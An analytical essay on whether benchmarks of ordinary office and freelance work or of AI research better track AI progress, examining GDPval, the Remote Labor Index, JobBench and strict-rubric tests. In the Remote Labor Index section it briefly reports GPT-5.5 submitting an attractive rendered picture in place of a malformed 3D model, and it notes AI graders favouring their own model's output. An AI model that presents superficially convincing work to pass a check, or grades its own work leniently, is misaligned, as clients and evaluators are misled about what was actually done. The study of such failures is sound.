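# Ordinary work or research tasks: which AI benchmarks track progress better

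## The question and the terms it needs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track them over time. Some benchmarks test ordinary professional work, such as preparing a price quote, drafting a legal memo or laying out a brochure. Others test research, including the research that goes into building AI. Developers, governments and forecasters use both kinds to judge how fast AI is advancing, but they disagree about which kind deserves more attention.

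In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI wrote in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that browsing the web, operating commercial software and doing standard office tasks would "likely be more important to track and benchmark" than performance on research and development (R&D). They offer this as advice to businesses near the end of the article. They base it on their claims that formal R&D contributes only modestly to economic growth, that a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement would probably stall, and that AI will take over many common jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job.

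Many people in AI laboratories and AI safety rank research tasks above ordinary work, because AI that can do AI research might speed up the arrival of all other AI abilities, including dangerous ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls the automation of AI R&D "a potential source of major strategic surprise". *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents it as a path to systems that could design their own successors.

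The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Erdil and Barnett's example of a less promising goal is a "Nobel Laureate"-level model that helps researchers in fields like biology and medicine, but their opponents care mostly about AI research. Someone could agree that office skills matter more than a talent for biology and still think AI research is the skill to watch. The Epoch AI article also argues against that view, but that argument is about feedback and could be wrong even if the economic one is right.

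### What a benchmark is supposed to track

Nobody can say which kind of benchmark is the better tracker without first naming what it should track. There are at least three candidates.

Benchmarks could track three kinds of change. The first is AI's effect on jobs and output, including which work firms hand over to AI, how employment and pay change, and how much more the economy produces. The second is the speed of AI progress itself, meaning how soon the next model comes and how much better it is. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists "Can AI do my job?" and "Can AI do AI R&D?" as separate questions. The third is how close AI is to dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

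AI research matters to the last two for different reasons. It could speed up progress, and some laboratories also treat the ability to automate it as a hazard in its own right. According to Toner and colleagues, several companies list this ability in their safety frameworks, the rules by which a company decides when a model needs stricter precautions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has a separate section on automated R&D. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed that section in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

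Which test is better can depend on what someone wants to know. A labour ministry that wants to know whether bookkeepers will need retraining learns more from a test of bookkeeping than from a test of speeding up the code that trains a neural network. A regulator who wants to know whether the next big jump in AI is four months away or twelve probably learns more from the second test. Someone worried about biological weapons may learn little from either and will want a test built for that purpose.

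The targets are linked, though, because faster AI progress would presumably bring forward the effects on jobs as well. How strongly they are linked depends on whether an AI highly capable at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks, which the workshop participants could not agree on. Some found it self-evident that it would, while others expected it to need costly data and adaptation for each new domain. If the first group is right, a benchmark of AI research is also an early, indirect benchmark of ordinary work, but if the second is right, scores on it could rise quickly while office work changes little.

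"Track" is also ambiguous, since it can mean recording what is happening or warning of what is about to happen. Toner and colleagues point out that benchmarks can serve as leading indicators, because an AI system must be able to do something before people adopt it for that purpose, but that benchmarks do not reflect real-world conditions. Field measures, which are taken from real work (usage logs, hours, headcount, output), are closer to the thing of interest but often come later.

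### Tasks, jobs and kinds of work

A task is one bounded piece of work with a result, such as a reconciled account or a repaired program. A job is a changing bundle of tasks plus the coordination between them, which includes deciding what to do next, asking a colleague, and noticing that the client has changed her mind. Benchmarks are made of tasks, but much of what people hope to learn from them is about jobs.

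Breaking jobs into tasks in this way is standard practice in labour economics, and much of it goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive at nonroutine problem-solving and communication. In US data from 1960 to 1998, they found labour moving away from routine tasks even within occupations that kept the same name. Their examples of nonroutine tasks, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque, are now dated because machine learning does not need anyone to write the rules down. Their method of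 working out what a technology does to each task, and then what is left of the job, has held up better.

The same literature distinguishes tasks from skills. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) describes a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing various tasks. A benchmark score records tasks done, so anyone who concludes from it that a model "can do accounting" is inferring a skill. That inference is riskier for an AI system than for a person, because people's abilities come in more familiar combinations.

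Researchers who need a list of tasks in the US economy can use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor. According to its online *Overview*, it has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 task statements. The tasks for medical scientists range from following safety procedures with toxic materials to writing grant applications, and each has a score for its importance to the occupation. The scores for what occupations demand come mostly from surveys of workers. A paper on the database's content model reports gaps, duplication and vague wording in these measures, but also sensible correlations with wages.

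The database includes research occupations alongside retail and clerical ones, so a benchmark that draws on it does not necessarily test ordinary work. The distinction depends on a task's purpose. Ordinary work means paid tasks across the general economy that do not aim to produce new knowledge. Research tasks aim to produce new knowledge or new technology, in any field. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to collecting R&D statistics, uses a stricter test that requires the activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A legal memo may tell a client something she didn't know, but that alone doesn't make it research. Difficulty doesn't affect the classification, so even a very hard tax return is ordinary work. Many researchers, including medical scientists who teach, spend part of their week on ordinary tasks.

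AI research is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Its boundaries are unclear. Toner and colleagues define the field by improvements in capability, and include designing and manufacturing better hardware where it contributes to improving AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explicitly add research on safety and security, and describe a sequence of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

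### Software engineering belongs to both groups

A programmer who repairs a database fault for an insurer is doing ordinary work. If she repairs the same fault in the system that stores an AI laboratory's training data, her keystrokes might be identical, but she is doing AI research because her work now helps build a better AI system.

Government statisticians faced this problem before benchmark designers did. Draft guidance in the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) counts routine programming as R&D if an R&D project needs it, to the extent that the software serves that project alone. Code that makes laboratory equipment record the data for a new experiment qualifies, but similar code written for another purpose has to meet the R&D criteria by itself. By the OECD's analysis, nearly 43% of US business R&D in 2021 went to software products and embedded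 software, and the guidance warns that small differences of judgement about what qualifies can greatly affect the reliability of the statistics.

A benchmark designer usually cannot apply a rule of this sort. In SWE-bench, a standard coding test, a model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. A bank and an AI laboratory may both depend on that codebase, and the designer cannot tell from the bug report whose work the fix will help.

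Both camps can claim the result, because software engineering is part of AI R&D and also a common everyday use of AI. Chan and colleagues call it a key component of AI R&D, but object that current benchmarks mainly cover it and neglect other stages, such as generating and prioritising ideas. Toner and colleagues put it, together with hardware engineering, at the lowest level of a scale that rises through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. In a report from its Economic Index, a study of what people use Claude for, Anthropic finds usage concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett cite programming as a part of R&D that tools have been automating for years, but elsewhere they list IT professionals among the more common jobs that they contrast with science.

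To see how much this can matter, suppose a model completes 24 of 80 ordinary tasks that don't involve software, 5 of 20 research tasks that don't involve software, and 16 of 20 software tasks.

| | Software counted as ordinary work | Software counted as research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work completed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Research completed | 5 of 20 (25%) | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |

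AI looks further along in ordinary work in the left-hand column and further along in research in the right-hand column, although the model and its answers are the same. The same problem affects trends. If software skills improve fastest, whichever group includes them will seem to be improving faster. Reporting software separately avoids this problem but makes the main result harder to state in a headline.

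### How a benchmark produces a number

Suppose a designer wants a score for legal memos. She needs a task set of, say, two hundred requests, each with the documents a junior lawyer would receive. She will be tempted to choose self-contained requests with checkable answers. Toner and colleagues say that "messy" tasks, those with imprecise instructions, a lot of background or other people involved, are drastically underrepresented in AI evaluations because clean tasks are easier to specify and grade. This selection happens before any model is tested, and it affects research benchmarks as much as office ones.

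The model then needs a way to open the documents and save a memo. The software that provides this is called a harness, or scaffold. It gives the model tools, files and a loop in which to act, see what happened and act again. The same model may do well in one harness and poorly in another, so the score measures the model and harness together, even when a chart shows only the model's name.

Next, someone or something has to grade the memos. Automatic tests can grade code. For a memo, the grader might be a lawyer with a list of criteria, a lawyer who compares two memos without knowing which one the AI wrote, or another AI model standing in for the lawyer. These graders reward different things. A grader using a list of criteria can miss poor choices about what to leave out, and one comparing two memos side by side may favour the one that is better laid out.

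A raw score of 60% means little without a human comparison. The designer can have professionals do the same tasks and ask graders whose work is better, which is roughly how Epoch AI describes the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real projects on freelancing platforms. She can also time the professionals and use those times to measure how long a task the model can complete. Both comparisons depend on which professionals she chooses and how much time and money they get, since a tired generalist is easier to match than a specialist with plenty of time.

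Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, through better instructions, better tools, more attempts or more computing time. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. It is unclear how much extra effort helps, but Epoch AI reports that experiments with longer thinking time tend to show logarithmic gains at best, where each doubling of thinking time adds about the same improvement as the last. The right amount of elicitation also depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability should try hard to elicit it, because a determined attacker would. To predict what will happen in an accounts department next year, it is probably more useful to test the product that accountants can buy, with the sort of instructions they would write.

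Developers may train their models to do well on a benchmark. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which a developer prioritizes high scores while its models lag in the abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure. A rising score is then poor evidence of how well a model does work outside the test, whether bookkeeping or AI research.

A benchmark may eventually reach saturation, the point at which top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. This can happen slightly below 100%, because a task with a faulty answer key may be impossible to pass honestly. After that, scores stay flat however quickly the models improve. Models may also improve without their scores changing if a test is so hard that they all score near zero.

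## How benchmarks of ordinary work are built

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI models with professionals on office tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) present it in *GDPval* as an early signal of economic change, since technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The quality of that signal depends on which tasks the test includes and who judged the results.

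### From the national accounts to a list of tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, healthcare, finance, retail trade, wholesale trade and information. In each sector they ranked occupations by total wages, which favours both large and well-paid occupations, and took up to five whose work is mostly digital. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

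GDPval used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. It weighted each task by O*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance, and kept the occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total. An occupation can therefore qualify with up to 40% of its weighted work done away from a computer. GDPval tests only the digital work, so a high score in a healthcare occupation is mostly evidence of how well a model handles that occupation's documents.

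Professionals then wrote the tasks from work they had done. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. One task for technical sales staff is to revise a quotation using price and freight references. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times, partly to check that a colleague could complete it with the files provided.

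The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. Task writers estimated that the median task takes a professional four hours and the longest takes 605. At the median wage for each occupation, the tasks are worth from $8.53 to about $32,000. Published scores come from a smaller public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. This smaller set involves 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (about 63%) but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (about 14%).

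Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive tacit knowledge. They also put the full context into each request, although office workers often have to find out what the task is before they can start. To test how much this context helps models, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

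### Blind comparison with a professional

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. One comparison takes over an hour on average. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at every task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings. They concede that the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

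At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. The original paper describes this as "just over half the tasks", but Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues corrected it to just under half in a later version of *GDPval*. A score of 50% would still be slightly below parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. Two equally good professionals compared this way would each win or tie more than half the time.

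Scores have risen quickly. In their analysis of costs, Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 35.2% for the later o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The best win-or-tie rate had reached at least 74% by February 2026, and Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, already describe GDPval scores as approaching saturation. Patwardhan and colleagues expected to avoid saturation because testers can always replace the professional's deliverable with one from a stronger model. The benchmark could then still rank models, but it would no longer compare them with professionals, which is the main reason people interested in jobs look at the score.

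Professional graders differ a lot about what counts as good work. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. They measure the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over the deliverables both graded. Agreement between professionals was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both picked winners by tossing a coin. An average over almost two thousand gradings can still be fairly stable, but a verdict on a single memo is weak evidence.

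A win-or-tie rate also counts every loss the same, whether the work was slightly weaker or harmful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a new group of experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of the ratings they preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% "catastrophic", a label for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis.

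It also isn't a measure of time saved. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals, but somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues model a worker who tries the AI once, reviews its work, and does the task herself if she isn't satisfied. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time for the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time she would need without AI. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total comes to about 360 minutes, so she works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o she would lose time, because she would reject most of its work after reading it. The calculation is rough and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, but it also probably undersells the AI, since workers would get quicker at reviewing and better at writing requests.

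### File formats and appearance

Graders see a finished document, so the way a model handles files affects its score. GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on plain-text deliverables, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to Claude's stronger visual and aesthetic abilities, but they caution that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so format may not explain the whole difference. The setups also differed, because the testers used Claude through its consumer interface, partly to get its new file-creation feature, and ran OpenAI's models through a programming interface with added tools.

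Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced had black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. They wrote a general instruction telling the model to turn each page into an image and look at it before submitting. The model then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, although its knowledge of law and accounting had not changed.

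Having the model check its files added about as much as having it think longer. The first gained five points, while moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort added up to 4.3 points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. Formatting matters, since a client who receives slides with text running off the page has a legitimate complaint. Still, part of the rise in GDPval scores since launch may come from models that check their files, so the scores may overstate how much professional judgement has improved.

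### The Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's researchers started with national statistics and worked down to tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with work that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The benchmark is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. The team rejected O*NET because even its detailed work activities include items like "Read materials to determine needed actions", so a benchmark could cover many of them without testing much. Instead, they used the 64 job categories of Upwork, a large freelancing platform.

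They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and paid them between $15 and $200 for each past project. This produced 550 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the deliverable. After filtering and cleaning these, and adding a few dozen pieces of rarer work that they commissioned or found online, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. The projects include 3D product animations, floor plans, a browser game and an interactive map of world happiness scores. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours and about $144,000 of work.

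Mazeika and colleagues filtered out a good deal of freelance work. They excluded projects that need a team, physical labour or a conversation with the client, and work such as search engine optimisation, whose results take weeks to appear. Evaluators also had to be able to view or listen to every deliverable in a web page, which ruled out desktop software and back-end programming. Most legal work was left out because of privacy concerns.

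They left out writing for a different reason. They say many projects in Upwork's content-writing category "can already be solved by AIs" and would provide little information, so they dropped that category and related ones, including business writing and sales copy. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for improvement, but the index cannot estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do, because it is missing some of the easiest work for AI. Mazeika and colleagues call their sample highly representative of remote knowledge work. The strongest evidence for this is that the average project takes about as long as the average job in a random sample from Upwork. The evidence that the sample represents the kinds of work people do is much weaker, because they removed so many kinds.

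Grading also differs from GDPval's. Evaluators know which deliverable is the human's, because they use it as a reference for what the client accepted. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the reference does. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria but dropped them, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes on a project, and the majority among three decides. Their training covers common faults in AI work, such as garbled text in images, which helps them catch real defects. But they are probably harder on the AI than someone who didn't know who had made the file.

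The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this figure isn't comparable to GDPval's 71% because almost every AI deliverable failed at launch. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. In a harder test, Mazeika and colleagues asked the evaluators to compare two AI deliverables with each other. The evaluators then agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, although they rarely picked opposite winners. The researchers also audited every success by hand and re-examined a random 50 projects, where they found no good AI work that the evaluators had missed. They expect agreement on the main measure to fall as AI deliverables improve.

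### From 2.5% to about 16%

The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, about 1.2% of the value of all projects. Some failures were obvious even to non-experts. Across all agents, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, audio editing, logos, advertisements, reports and simple data visualisations.

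A rate this close to zero changes by one project at a time, so Mazeika and colleagues added a second measure that can show improvement even among failed projects. Evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables, and the results determine Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. The researchers set the human professionals' score at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that evaluators will prefer the higher-rated work. Manus scored 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. Newer models generally ranked higher, which suggests that AI was getting closer to acceptable work even though nearly all of its work was still unacceptable.

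The automation rate then climbed to 16.1% in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. By 21 July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* listed the rate as 15.8%. This would fit 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators may have graded the rest since then. The difference between 16.1% and 15.8% is too small to affect any conclusion.

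The test conditions also changed along with the models, which matters more. In the original runs, an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce, and no run cost more than $30. In the new runs, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and set a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output costs more. Agents had a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when they needed one. A separate AI critic inspected each deliverable and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The center defends these choices as closer to how people use the models, which seems right. But the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines better models with better elicitation, and without a run of an old model under the new conditions, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

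I doubt elicitation accounts for most of it, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in similar software and still differed by a factor of two, though their budgets also differed. Newer models also haven't always scored higher. The Decoder notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, below several older systems. None of the three Fable 5 projects that the center presents as examples would have passed as finished work. One was an engagement ring that looked good in the rendered picture but had a low-effort design for the prongs that hold the stone.

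### Why AI judges give scores that are too high

Human grading is slow and expensive, which limits how often anyone can update these benchmarks. Both teams tried to automate it. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point gap was larger for work from OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier findings that models tend to rate their own output more highly. They also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, because the grader has no internet access, runs only Python code and has trouble with sounds other than speech. They recommend human experts for any result that matters.

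For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a more ambitious judge. It is an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its results for four earlier models matched those of human graders, then applied it to two models it had never graded.

| Models graded | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, AI judge |
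|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's scores for the new models were two to three times too high. According to the center, this is because judging a project properly takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, turn it around and notice if a wall is missing, and current agents are worst at operating such software. For a bathroom redesign, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that would pass if the judge looked at nothing else. It had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was a malformed block without textures.

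For tracking progress, the change in the judge's error matters more than its size. A judge that always doubled the score would still show the right rate of growth. This one was accurate for the old models but scored the new ones far too high, so it would have shown an almost sixfold rise when the real one was about two and a half times, from 3.3% to Opus 4.8's 8.33%. Better models presumably produce work whose faults are harder to see, which would make the problem worse with each generation. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a developer choose between two versions of a product, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how much work AI can take over.

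### Which work the benchmarks leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are two of many tests for AI agents, systems that act step by step in software or on the web. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compared them with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. The benchmarks cover office work, coding, web browsing and science. To keep costs down, the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks, stopping when new tasks no longer added new kinds of work. GPT-5 then matched each sampled task to the occupations and activities it resembled. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about nine times out of ten.

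They found that the great majority of benchmark tasks fall in the "computer and mathematical" group of occupations, which has only 7.6% of US employment. Other largely digital work gets few of the benchmark examples. By their estimate, management work is 88% digital but gets 1.4% of the examples, legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and gets 0.7%. They found a similar pattern when they sorted tasks by activity instead of occupation. Benchmark tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when jobs are weighted by how much each activity matters to them. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

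Like Toner and colleagues, Wang and colleagues blame the convenience of tasks that are easy to specify and grade. They grant that better software skills could speed up other kinds of work, but a coding test won't measure what is specific to, say, contract law.

Of the 43 benchmarks, GDPval has the best coverage on Wang and colleagues' measures, even though they used only its 220 public tasks. It reaches 47.8% of the occupational groups and 58.5% of the activities, compared with 13.0% and 17.1% for SWE-bench. The Remote Labor Index reaches 21.7% and 17.1%, but these figures don't represent it fairly, because they are based on only nine of its projects. Its designers keep 230 private to stop developers from training on them. Coverage is also a generous measure, because a single task is enough to count a group as reached. The number of tasks doesn't show how much attention a benchmark gets either,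 since 20,000 similar coding exercises may influence developers less than 220 office tasks that appear in every announcement of a new model.

Even so, this imbalance means that an average of the available agent benchmarks mostly measures progress in software, not in work as a whole. Software engineering is also a large part of AI research, so such an average might be a better guide to what is happening in AI laboratories than in offices. A forecaster who wants to know about offices has to select benchmarks like GDPval deliberately.

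### Choosing tasks by what workers want to hand over

GDPval's designers picked occupations by the wages they earn. Li and colleagues think this is the wrong starting point, because it treats AI as a replacement for the worker. They released their own benchmark, JobBench, in May 2026. It starts from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation by how much they would like an AI to take them over. Li and colleagues kept the occupations with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale, then ranked these by total wages. JobBench has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, with half the tasks in a main set and half in an easier one.

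The tasks for reporters and technical sales staff show the difference. In GDPval, a reporter's task is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources. According to the survey, reporters most want to delegate checking facts against reference material. In the JobBench task, the agent gets several years of water-quality data, federal guidance and surveillance reports, and must find where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities are at high risk. For technical sales staff, the GDPval task is to revise a quotation, while the JobBench task is to assemble a complete bid from a customer's request, a site survey, internal prices, a product catalogue and a competitor's offer.

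Li and colleagues also grade differently, by breaking each task into yes-or-no criteria, 35.6 on average, such as whether a particular number is correct. Criteria that depend on each other form a chain, and the agent earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so an agent that reaches the right conclusion from the wrong data gets nothing for that chain. The score for a task is the weight of the completed chains divided by the weight of all chains. This makes grading less subjective than comparing two finished reports and lets an AI model do it for about $2 per full run. Li and colleagues checked that model against a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, and found nearly identical scores. Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement with professionals, as the Remote Labor Index showed, although checking a number is much easier than judging a bathroom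 design.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result on the main set, scoring 45.9% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. GPT-5.5 reached 42.7%, and no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI got above 19%. The harness also affected scores, as GPT-5.4 got 38.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.1% in an alternative called OpenClaw.

One filter makes these scores hard to compare with those of the Remote Labor Index. To check that a task's grading requirements were achievable, Li and colleagues ran several agents on it repeatedly and kept it only if, between them, the agents met more than 90% of the requirements at least once. But this check also excludes valid tasks that no current AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, removed work that AI already did well. These two decisions partly explain why AI scores 16% on one benchmark and 46% on the other.

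I doubt that choosing tasks by workers' wishes separates helping people from replacing them as cleanly as Li and colleagues hope. If a reporter spends most of her week checking facts and would love to stop, an AI that does it well might free her for interviews, or her editor might decide he needs fewer reporters. The AI's score would be the same in both cases. Workers' wishes could still help predict which tools people will adopt willingly. Wages are a more natural basis for estimating how much paid work is exposed to AI, because a sample of unwanted tasks leaves out the work people want to keep.

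## Why scores on similar office work differ so widely

By February 2026, graders had judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on about three quarters of GDPval's tasks. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, also consists of professional work, but its scores are much lower. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best score may now be higher, but new models alone are unlikely to close a gap this large.

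### Passing only if every criterion is met

GDPval's graders compare an AI's work with a professional's, so a flawed AI memo can win if the professional's memo has worse flaws. Many newer tests instead use a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, and the model passes only if its work meets all of them.

This rule can produce low scores from fairly good work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. If its chance on each criterion is 84%, it passes only 3% of tasks. The number of criteria matters as much as the quality of the work:

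| Chance of meeting each criterion | All-pass rate, 4 criteria | All-pass rate, 20 criteria | All-pass rate, 50 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 8% |
| 84% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A professional who also meets each criterion 95% of the time would score 36% on the all-pass test, the same as the model. In a blind comparison between them, the model would win or tie at least half the time. An all-pass score therefore can't show how close a model is to human performance unless someone also grades professionals by the same rule.

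GDP.pdf, a set of 100 questions about long professional documents, shows how much scores on real tasks depend on whether partial credit counts. Surge AI, the training-data company that made it, found that GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of tasks. The model is given the document it needs, so the gap doesn't come from having to search a company's files. Newer models have improved only moderately on the 25% figure. The best score on Artificial Analysis' own version of the test, the *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, is 33.4%.

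The calculation with 20 criteria assumes independence, meaning that missing one criterion doesn't change the chance of missing another. This is rarely true of real work. In one task from *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of 130 healthcare and finance tasks (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), the model has to check whether a fund's reports can go out to a new client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, which makes a holding worth about $260,000 appear to be worth $26 million. A model that overlooks this fails three criteria, because it doesn't find the error, state its size, or hold the reports until someone corrects it.

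Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model might get nearly everything right on one and half of it wrong on the next. Both effects concentrate failures in some attempts and leave more attempts with none, so the all-pass rate is usually higher than you would calculate from the average by assuming failures are independent.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 480 tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of criteria on average and met every criterion for a task 24.0% of the time. Tasks have about four criteria each, so if meeting one criterion had no bearing on meeting the others, the model would have met them all only a little over 2% of the time. Part of the difference arises because some tasks have only one criterion, but the model probably also tended to get a task either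 mostly right or mostly wrong.

DAYJOB's results suggest the same. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 24.7% of its attempts at healthcare tasks, which typically have about 50 criteria. If the criteria were independent, it would need to meet each one about 97% of the time to get that score, and practically all its attempts would meet at least 90% of them. Only 62.4% did, so more than a third of attempts missed over a tenth of what the experts wanted. The all-pass rule exaggerates how often models fail, but many of these failures aren't near misses.

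Strict scoring also makes sense because Finley and colleagues don't weight criteria by importance, so a more lenient threshold can let a serious mistake through. In the fund task, a model could find the $25.7 million overstatement, give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and still meet 95% of the criteria. But the strict rule also fails a model that gets both right and doesn't mention that typing in prices by hand is a weak control. Vidgen and colleagues reduce this problem by listing only one to ten essential criteria per task. The top scores on APEX-Agents and DAYJOB are both about 24%, but this is a coincidence, because passing four essential criteria is a different achievement from passing fifty of mixed importance.

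Long lists of criteria also magnify grading errors. When Vidgen and colleagues compared their AI judge with human experts, it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the experts considered met. That error rate hardly matters with four criteria, but with 50, a judge that made such errors independently would pass a flawless deliverable only 38% of the time. This figure is probably too low, because the APEX judge correctly passed all 480 of the experts' reference answers, and DAYJOB's judge is more thorough, opening the files and recalculating values. However, Finley and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with human experts, and with lists this long even a small error rate would lower the scores noticeably.

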